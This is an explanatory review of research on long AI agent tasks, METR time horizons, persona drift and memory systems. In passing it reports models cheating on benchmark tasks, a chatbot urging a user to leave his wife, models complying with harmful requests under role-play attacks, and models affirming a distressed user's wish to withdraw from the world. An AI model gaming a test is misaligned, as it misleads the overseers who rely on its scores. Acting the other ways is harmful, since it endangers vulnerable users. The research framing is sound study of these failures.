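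Running the same agent on the same task several times helps show whether its failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row as it is to succeed once on a task four times as long. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the length at which a single run does. Zhao cites a study of METR's data that found this length was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, that means the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curve suggests.

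This inference holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving two open reasoning models the same generated problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared opening steps when they had to do twice as many steps in total. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for much of the difference. At least on these problems, a step is harder when it is part of a longer task, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during real work.

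That matters for predicting how an agent will do on a task of a given length, but less for whether scaling hits a ceiling, because a model with a lower failure rate can do longer tasks whether the rate rises, falls or stays flat.

### Do long failures become more random?

An agent can fail by pursuing the wrong thing consistently or by doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard decomposition from statistics:

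average squared error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a mean squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 7 half of the time and 13 the other half also has a mean squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 100%. A model that answers 10 half of the time and 16 the other half has a bias² of 9 and a variance of 9, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

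The researchers found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, in every task and frontier model they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

This claim is about how models fail rather than how often they fail. If a larger model reduced bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 9 to 3, its total error would drop from 18 to 4, while its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, would rise from 50% to 75%. Models could therefore improve steadily on long tasks even as a larger share of their failures became random.

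Random failures are also easier to deal with if someone can check the result. An agent that succeeds half of the time at random needs two attempts on average, but retrying doesn't help if the agent always misunderstands the task. On METR's tasks, many failures seem to recur when the agent tries again. Zhao cites a finding that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

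### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. In the original study, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

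By early 2026, the best agents were becoming too capable for the tests to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

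Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

In November, METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information.

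If a working week is 40 hours and agents succeed half of the time at that length, the half-life model gives a failure rate of 0.03% per minute of human work. For Opus 4.5's five hours, it gives 0.23%. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. But results like these contradict the strong form of LeCun's argument, that models which write one token at a time can't do long tasks. Scale may explain only part of the progress.

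A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. An agent may finish days of human work in a few hours, so a long time horizon doesn't prove that the agent can run for days without losing track of what it is doing.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

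Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for agents than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the tasks behind its original trend all came from software engineering and research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons like METR's with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models of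 September, Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. The 80% threshold also exaggerates the role of length. If more than a fifth of the jobs at a company fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password or an unclear request, an agent can't reach 80% at any length, even if it never makes a mistake. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job an employee could hand over to an agent.

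Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's new suite includes some tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

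Accumulated small errors are a poor explanation for the failures METR (2026) saw when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An agent that starts with the wrong measure of success can produce something useless even if it carries out every later step perfectly. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

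Progress since then has been clearest where software can check the answer. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. If that is why judgment lags, longer training on checkable tasks could keep extending the time horizon but do much less to improve the decisions that determine whether a long project is worth finishing.

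## Does a model keep the same character through a long conversation?

An agent can carry out every step of a long task correctly and still change its manner or values. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* retells an early case in which a chatbot behaved more and more strangely over a two-hour conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, until it told him that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a model's gradual departure from its usual character. They have found it in therapy-like chats, coding sessions and role-play, but they measure it in different ways, and the measures don't always agree.

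### Where the character comes from

A model that has only been pretrained has no character of its own. The next line of a novel or a forum argument depends on who is speaking or writing, so a model trained to predict it learns to imitate a wide range of people and fictional characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant.

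Their best evidence is that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in conversations that have nothing to do with code. This makes sense if the model is learning what kind of character it plays, since someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways too. The effect disappears when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, because writing it then shows only that the character follows instructions.

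The Assistant also inherits traits from the people in the training text. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but if it is roughly right, the other characters are still in the model after post-training, and the right text could bring one out. *Many Are My Names* (2026) is consistent with this account, as it identifies features inside a model that shift it between answering as the Assistant and playing a role.

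### Why a long conversation might change it

Some personas exist only as instructions at the start of the context. A model divides its attention among all the tokens in its context, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes a common hypothesis that the instructions lose influence as other text accumulates. If every token received equal attention, a 300-token description of a persona would get 30% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.3% in a context of 100,000. Real models divide their attention unequally, so they can still pick out the instructions, but a longer context contains more text that can draw attention away from them.

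This can't be the whole explanation, because the default Assistant is stored in the model's parameters and needs no instructions. The conversation is also evidence about who is speaking, so if the last ten replies were mystical or intimate, the next one is likely to be too. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in their experiment, where a record full of wrong sums made further wrong sums more likely. Training that rewards agreeable answers may also push the model towards whatever tone the user seems to want.

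Neither explanation means that drift must keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' divergence from a reference levelled off during conversations, and that reminders could change the level. Suppose each turn adds one unit of divergence and removes a fifth of what was already there. The total then levels off at five units, where each turn removes as much as it adds.

### A direction inside the model

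Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, which made 1,200 answers per role.
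2. A judge model discarded the answers in which the model had not really played the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself.
4. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the list for the default Assistant. The result is a direction in the space of activations, the Assistant Axis.

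As a check, they found the single direction that best captured the differences among the roles, without using the Assistant's own activations. In all three models, this direction lay close to the Assistant Axis, with roles like consultant and reviewer at one end and roles like bard and ghost at the other. The default Assistant was almost at one end. In these models, characters therefore differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

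Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three models played the user.

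The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Much of the drift may therefore be a response to increasingly personal messages, rather than an effect of conversation length alone. The drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen began as an information broker who helped with insider trading, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back into the Assistant's range. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests in every rerun, but after these questions it refused one in half of them.

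The further the character Qwen had just played was from the Assistant, the more likely Qwen was to comply with a harmful request on the next turn (the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52). But distance alone doesn't show that a character will behave badly, because an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant and the demon complied more often.

### Keeping activations within a range

To stabilise the persona, Lu and colleagues changed the activations while the model was running:

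h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis h lies, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. This is called activation capping, although here it sets a lower limit.

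They tested it on Qwen and Llama with prompts that tell the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so around three in ten would still succeed after a cut of that size.

Those prompts are attacks. For conversations that drift by themselves, the evidence is a handful of replays. In one, a user who thought they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen assured them that they were not losing touch with reality, but with capping it hedged. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, and recognised the user's distress only when capped. These examples don't show how often capping would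 help. Lu and colleagues also tested no frontier models and turned off Qwen's reasoning.

### Drift in long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which may work for thousands of steps. Their software copies a recorded session at some point, asks the copy a question, and then discards the copy so that the question can't affect later measurements. One question is about the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might answer "Python".

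A judge model scores each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant). The software runs each question twice, once after the real session and once after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is the filler score minus the session score. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from 10 organisations on one session of 9,643 steps, testing nearly all the models at 12 points in the session. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. Factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, showed no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested on them. The models had become more likely to express tastes and feelings, but they still identified themselves as AI systems, as questions like "Who are you?" also showed little gap.

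Most of the change came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same level by step 25. Instructions gradually losing influence as the context grows can't explain such an early change.

When a context fills up, coding agents usually replace the older part with a summary. Across 169 such summaries in 57 sessions, the average gap changed by only 0.03 points. Summarizing therefore seems to do little to restore the original persona, even though it removes most of the text that could have changed it.

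The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. Their combined figure was 0.037, about 1% of the scale, so the model hardly drifted on average.

A small gap doesn't always mean a stable persona, either. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was expressing preferences from the start. When told to output one command and nothing else, it typically wrote 7.85 times as much after the real session as after filler. This was the largest increase among the four Claude models on that session, even though Opus 4.1 was the only one whose persona score had not dropped.

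### Whose words were they?

The session came from Claude Code, so most of the 23 models were continuing a conversation written by another model. GPT-5 and Mistral Large, for example, were given Claude's replies in place of their own. A model that then sounds less like its usual self may just be imitating Claude. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they tested none of the 23 models on its own session.

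Other results make imitation a plausible explanation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate one another for 20 turns. The models took on their partners' style, and Claude Haiku influenced its partners especially strongly. In the coding study, shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work changed the persona score about as much as the real history did, so the general style of the text seems to matter more than what happened in a particular session. Sessions from OpenAI's Codex also caused drift, but only about half as much as Claude Code sessions did in the same model.

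This helps explain why Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding while Ding and colleagues found a lot. In Lu and colleagues' study, the models wrote their own replies. The two teams also measured drift at different moments. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model answered coding questions, which tend to keep it in the Assistant's range. Ding and colleagues told the model to set the coding aside, then asked about its tastes. A model could behave like a normal assistant throughout the coding and still answer the personal question differently afterwards.

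The measures also differ. Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that stayed in range during coding conversations, had an average gap of 0.469 in the coding-session study, with a positive gap in all 57 sessions. When Ding and colleagues pushed its activations back towards the Assistant end of the axis, its persona score fell by 0.24 instead of recovering. This shows that a model's position on the axis and the way its answers sound can change independently. It doesn't refute the axis, because they tried this at only one layer, whereas capping worked best across several.

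### Rules that a model remembers but breaks

Users can also define a persona themselves, for example by asking for a particular voice or a limit of three bullet points per answer. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) test whether models keep to such rules. In each conversation, the user states one lasting rule and then makes related requests without repeating it. At one of five depths, from turn 3 to turn 12, the model must answer a request while obeying the rule. Zhu and Yuan also ask the model to state the rule in a copy of the conversation, to distinguish forgetting the rule from failing to apply it.

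Seven models each took 125 tests. DeepSeek-v4-Flash passed all of them, five others passed 90% to 98%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro passed 62.4%. The average pass rate barely changed as these conversations went on, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12.

The model could still state the rule in 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), or in 84.4% of failures when Gemini is excluded. Better memory would therefore not have prevented most of these failures. Some of the 70 replies may have obeyed the rule, though, because a reply also failed if it handled the current request badly.

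Six of the models also took a longer test of numerical, formatting and logical rules, passing 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50, they recalled every numerical rule but followed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the reply, such as the number of words. Such counting is difficult for language models in any conversation and has little to do with character.

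### Reminders and retraining

Restating the persona is the simplest remedy. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens reminding the model that it is an AI assistant and has no aesthetic preferences, along with a sample of a correctly formatted answer. They compared it with other insertions on ten sessions, using Claude Sonnet 5:

| Text inserted | Average persona score (0 to 3) |
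|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| A similar exchange about converting units | 2.00 |
| The reminder with a sample answer | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, stated twice | 2.99 |

The exchange about units, which has nothing to do with personas, closed about a third of the gap between no insertion and the reminder, so part of the benefit comes from any short, orderly exchange. The rest is less impressive because telling the model it has no preferences nearly gives it the answer to a question about its favourite programming language. The reminder's effect did last with Sonnet 4.5, whose score was still perfect after 20 more turns.

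Reminders helped less when the persona was more detailed. Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and four judges regularly rated 18 symptoms. Repeating the whole persona reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Intervening only after drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

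Specific corrections reduced drift by 87%. A monitoring model identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote the student a short instruction about them. However, the monitor used the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so its instructions were aimed at the measure itself. A fairer trial would score the result with a different instrument.

Developers can also train for consistency directly. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a therapy patient, a student and a chat partner. Simulated patients tend to recover from depression after a few kind words, perhaps because RLHF favours a cheerful manner. In these roles the model drifts towards the Assistant, whereas in the therapy-like conversations it drifted away from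 it.

Another model judged whether each reply in a conversation fitted the assigned persona, and this judgment was used as the training reward. Compared with the untrained model, the share of consistent replies rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. The student had the least room to improve because 82% of its replies were already consistent before training. This method worked better than training on example conversations, and consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

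The model's size stayed the same and only its training changed, so the improvement supports the claim that ordinary training has the wrong target. The researchers did not train the default Assistant this way. The method should in principle work for it too, if the judge can determine what the Assistant's character is supposed to be.

### Does size or reasoning predict drift?

An early study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), found that larger models drifted more. They tended to invent details about themselves and then treat those details as true. Ding and colleagues' results lean the same way when one compares models from the same developer:

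| Developer | Smaller model's drift gap | Larger model's drift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Command R7B: −0.15 | Command A: 0.47 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small: 0.27 | Mistral Large: 0.50 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 30B: 0.33 | Nemotron Super 120B: 0.83 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 0.65 | GPT-5: 0.28 |

The larger model drifted more in three of the four pairs. A model that is better at picking up patterns from its context may also be better at picking up the context's style. But the models in each pair differ in training as well as size, and NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter model drifted less than its 30-billion one. In Zhu and Yuan's test, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash did better than their larger versions, but the difference of about five tests out of 125 is too small to establish a trend.

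Whether a model is a reasoning model doesn't predict drift either. The average gap was 0.51 for the 12 reasoning models in Ding and colleagues' panel and 0.35 for the other 11, but gaps among the reasoning models alone ranged from −0.05 to 1.00.

The newest models differ the most. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of only 0.04. If scale steadily increased or reduced drift, we would not expect such large differences between versions of one product or between frontier models. Post-training choices are a more likely cause, but developers don't publish enough about them for anyone to check.

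In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) argues that assistants' personas have become less coherent even as the models have become more capable. In nostalgebraist's view, older models wrote in a generic, templated way, while recent ones like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 vary their style and pivot suddenly. Their personalities seem to have changed in the same way.

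One reply is that an older model stayed the same partly because it lacked range. Answering every question in the same five-paragraph format makes someone easy to recognise, but a person with a strong character can still change their tone to suit the occasion. Ko and Geiping's debates offer some support for this reply. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a style characteristic of that model, and repeated runs ended similarly. The September results also don't show a general decline, since GPT-6 hardly drifted.

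These results only partly address nostalgebraist's observation, which is about whether everything a model writes seems to come from one character. Drift is a change within one conversation. A model could drift very little in each conversation and still seem like a different character in the next one. Nobody has measured consistency between conversations across model generations in a way that could settle the question.

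### Drift or adaptation?

A good assistant should change during a conversation. If the woman who has just learned of her fiancé's gambling debts talks to an assistant all evening, it should drop the jokes and bullet points, and it might become warmer as she explains what has happened. But it has drifted if by midnight it is telling her that it alone understands her and that she needs nobody else. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen made a similar promise to an isolated user.

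Her distress is a good reason for the assistant to speak more gently, but not for it to stop caring whether she has friends to call. Tests of persona drift often can't distinguish between these two kinds of change. Asking for a story in a rougher, more ironic voice moves a model away from the Assistant on the Assistant Axis, even though the model is doing what the user wanted. Ding and colleagues' judge marks a model down for naming a favourite programming language, which some developers may be happy for it to do. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise a character for changing its mind with good reason.

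Methods that hold a model to its starting point can also keep it from adapting when the user's instructions change. Zhu and Yuan used software that repeatedly reminded models of the user's rule, which helped as long as the rule stayed the same. When the user had changed or withdrawn the rule but the software kept repeating the old version, models obeyed the old version in 74.3% of cases. That fell to zero once the software updated its reminders.

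## What does a model carry from one session to the next?

Tests of persona drift follow a model through one conversation. When the user closes it and opens another, the new session starts with a fresh context, and the model's parameters are the same as before, because in ordinary use nothing changes them. Researchers call such a model stateless. It computes each reply from its parameters and the text in front of it, plus some randomness in the choice of tokens:

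reply = f(parameters, context)

The same is true between two turns of one conversation. An assistant can refer at turn 4 to what the user wrote at turn 3 only because the software includes turn 3 in the context again. Servers often keep their calculations on the earlier text to avoid repeating them, but those calculations depend entirely on the text. So the parent's remark about her daughter's nut allergy can affect next week's cake recipe only if some software stores it and puts it back into the context.

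### A secret that nobody wrote down

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested what happens to a choice that a model never writes down. They told a model to secretly pick one of ten numbers, and a second model tried to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which number it had picked. The original game continued without that question, so asking it couldn't affect later answers.

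GPT-4o named a different number on 43% of turns, DeepSeek-v3.1 on 38% and Seed-1.6 on 17%. When ten named things replaced the numbers, the rates were 23%, 38% and 11%. Nearly every game included at least one change. Turning on reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others.

The most likely explanation is that the models never chose a number. The context contains no record of a choice, so each copy has to pick a number that fits the answers so far. If four numbers still fit and each were equally likely to be picked, two consecutive copies would disagree 75% of the time. Models pick some numbers more often than others, which may be why most of the disagreement rates are lower.

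A stateless model could still pass this test by working out the same number from the opening text every time. Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to do roughly that. At each turn, the training minimised

α · D(Pₜ ‖ P₁) + β · L

P₁ is the set of probabilities the model gave to the ten numbers when first asked, and Pₜ is the same set at turn t. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets match and grows as they differ more. L is the ordinary prediction loss on the model's answers about which number it picked, and α and β set the weight of each term.

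| Training | Turns on which the number changed | Games with at least one change | Games with an open contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% | 100% |
| L only | 31.6% | 76.2% | 14.3% |
| D only | 14.0% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Both | 14.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

(The paper's formula defines the last column the other way round, but its discussion treats a lower figure as better.)

Training on D made the choice much steadier, but the model's answers still contradicted one another. Training on L alone removed most of the contradictions but hardly steadied the choice. The two faults therefore seem to need different remedies, at least in this one small model. Luo and colleagues report that the goals shifted unless the context included the chosen target, so a simpler fix could be to let the model write its number in a note that the other player can't see.

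### The Narrative Continuity Test

Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, argues that a stateless model can't be the same conversation partner over time, "regardless of scale". The test has five requirements, and a system must meet all of them together:

- **Situated memory.** The system keeps important facts, knows when it learned them and uses them at the right moment. A food allergy that the user mentions in session 1 should shape a meal plan in session 5.
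- **Goal persistence.** Aims such as accuracy survive social pressure. The system doesn't begin to concede that vaccines cause autism because the user insists.
- **Autonomous self-correction.** It notices its own mistakes, and corrections last. In Natangelo's example, a user has an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The assistant suggests aspirin, the user objects, and the assistant then suggests an antibiotic with the same risk.
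- **Stylistic and semantic stability.** It keeps its voice and its positions, or explains why they have changed.
- **Persona and role continuity.** An assistant that only explains medical information doesn't start prescribing.

Natangelo expects the usual remedies to fail. A longer context window holds more text but doesn't mark an allergy as more important than small talk. RLHF rewards replies that people like in the moment. Systems that look up old notes are no better, because "re-reading a diary every few seconds is not a sign of memory". Natangelo thinks a model needs a lasting internal record of its priorities, past corrections and permitted role, which shapes every token it produces.

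This conceptual paper reports no experiments and sets no pass mark. It describes four public incidents, but at least two have little to do with continuity, since a system with perfect memory could have failed in the same way. Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave instructions for an assault in reply to queries that openly mentioned sexual violence, and Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that didn't exist.

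The architectural argument also overlooks the difference between a model and the system around it. Suppose the software saves notes after each exchange and supplies them before the next one:

(reply, new notes) = f(parameters, message, old notes)

The function f is still stateless, but the notes give the whole system a state, and they influence every token because they are in the context. Natangelo wants users to be able to see the lasting record, check how it has changed and revoke parts of it. A text file makes all of that easy. The paper leaves open whether a stateless system could pass, so its claim is a prediction about current designs, not a proof of impossibility.

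### Would a longer window be enough?

With a long enough context window, an assistant could keep everything. But someone who exchanges 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words, fills a million-token window in 50 days, and doubling the window adds another 50. Long contexts are also expensive. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured three open models and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

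A model's advertised context window is the amount of text it accepts, but its answers may get worse long before the window is full. Chroma's *Context Rot* reported this decline in 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation, even on simple tasks. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models now score near the maximum on RULER, long the standard test, but not on OOLONG, which requires a model to find and combine many facts scattered through a text.

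Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included finding passages, combining scattered facts, understanding code and recalling details of long conversations. Each score averages performance over a range of lengths, with more weight on the longer ones:

| Model | Lengths up to 128,000 | Lengths up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
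| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 |

Across all 26 models, the score fell by an average of 24% when the longer inputs were included. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, at 8.5%. Part of the average drop occurred because the software cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's context window, which is 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5. But the scores understate the decline on the tasks that grew, because one of the three parts of each score comes from tasks that are identical in both columns.

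The decline also depends on the type of task and its difficulty. GPT-5.2's score for finding passages fell from 88 to 47, while it still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in its context. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks with about 128,000 tokens, but their scores dropped steeply when the tasks became harder. If an assistant could be trusted only up to 128,000 tokens, the user who exchanges 20,000 a day would reach that limit in less than a week.

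None of this suggests a fixed ceiling. The best models lose much less than the average, and models released since May 2026 may lose even less. But a context window of any fixed size eventually fills, so an assistant meant to be used for years needs a way to choose what to keep.

### Working from notes

Belcak and colleagues tested how much an agent loses when it works from its own notes. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did six sets of long tasks, such as repairing software and handling customers' requests under an airline's rules. In one version, the model had the full history in its context. In another, whenever the context approached a limit of between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, the model summarized the state of the work, and a new conversation began with only the task and that summary.

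Scores with summaries ranged from 3.7 points below the full-history score to 5.6 points above it. For each model, no more than 5 of the 22 combinations of task set and limit lost over two points. The researchers then made the agent start a new conversation after every single action:

| Model and test | Full history | New conversation after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, software repair | 70.0 | 70.2 |
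| Opus 4.5, command-line tasks | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, software repair | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, command-line tasks | 87.6 | 84.3 |

An agent that loses everything but its notes after each step can therefore do long, connected work almost as well as one with its full history. This is the best evidence that statelessness alone doesn't prevent coherence. However, these tasks are easier than helping a user over months, because every new conversation repeats the goal and the half-repaired code stays where the agent left it. With a user, it is harder to know what to write down. When a parent mentions nuts, for example, nobody knows yet that the remark will matter for a cake.

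Notes also lose information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses. If its notes have a fixed size, it must eventually drop some outcomes, and it will fail if someone asks for one of those. They propose keeping a complete record outside the context and letting the agent search it.

A larger context window can help even when an agent has notes. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8, one with a window of 200,000 tokens and the other with a million, on 42 long tasks. Both could use files and progress notes. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve.

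### How a memory system works

A memory system automates this note-taking across sessions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) divides the design choices into how a system builds memories, how it organises and retrieves them, and how it keeps the cost down. A typical system would handle the nut allergy like this:

1. **Saving.** During or after Monday's conversation, a model picks out what seems worth keeping and writes a dated note: "Daughter cannot eat nuts."
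2. **Indexing.** Another model turns the note into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. **Retrieving.** When the parent asks for a birthday cake recipe, the software turns her request into a vector b and compares it with the vector a of each note, using (a · b) / (|a| |b|). The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software puts the few notes with the highest values into the context.
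4. **Using.** The model writes the recipe with those notes in front of it.

If saving, retrieving and using the note each work 95% of the time, the parent gets a safe recipe 86% of the time (0.95³). Retrieval is a weak point, because "birthday cake" may match six notes about last year's party more closely than the one about nuts. Natangelo describes this problem of priority. A short list of vital facts that the software loads every time, whatever the user asks, can help.

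OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, works partly this way. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (Odriozola Schick, 2026) describes its original design, which keeps daily logs and a curated long-term memory file as plain text, loads the logs when a session starts and finds older material with search tools. MemGPT, an earlier system, has the model manage its own memory by calling functions that move information between the context and an archive, much as an operating system moves data between fast memory and a disk. When the context overflows, MemGPT writes a new summary from the old one and the messages it is about to remove.

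Odriozola Schick warns that errors build up when each summary is based on the last. If each rewrite preserved 98% of the details, only 36% would survive 50 rewrites. The paper's evidence is the author's own use of one system over about 60 sessions, without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how fast real systems lose information. Keeping the original messages, as one OpenClaw plugin does, lets a system check its summaries against them.

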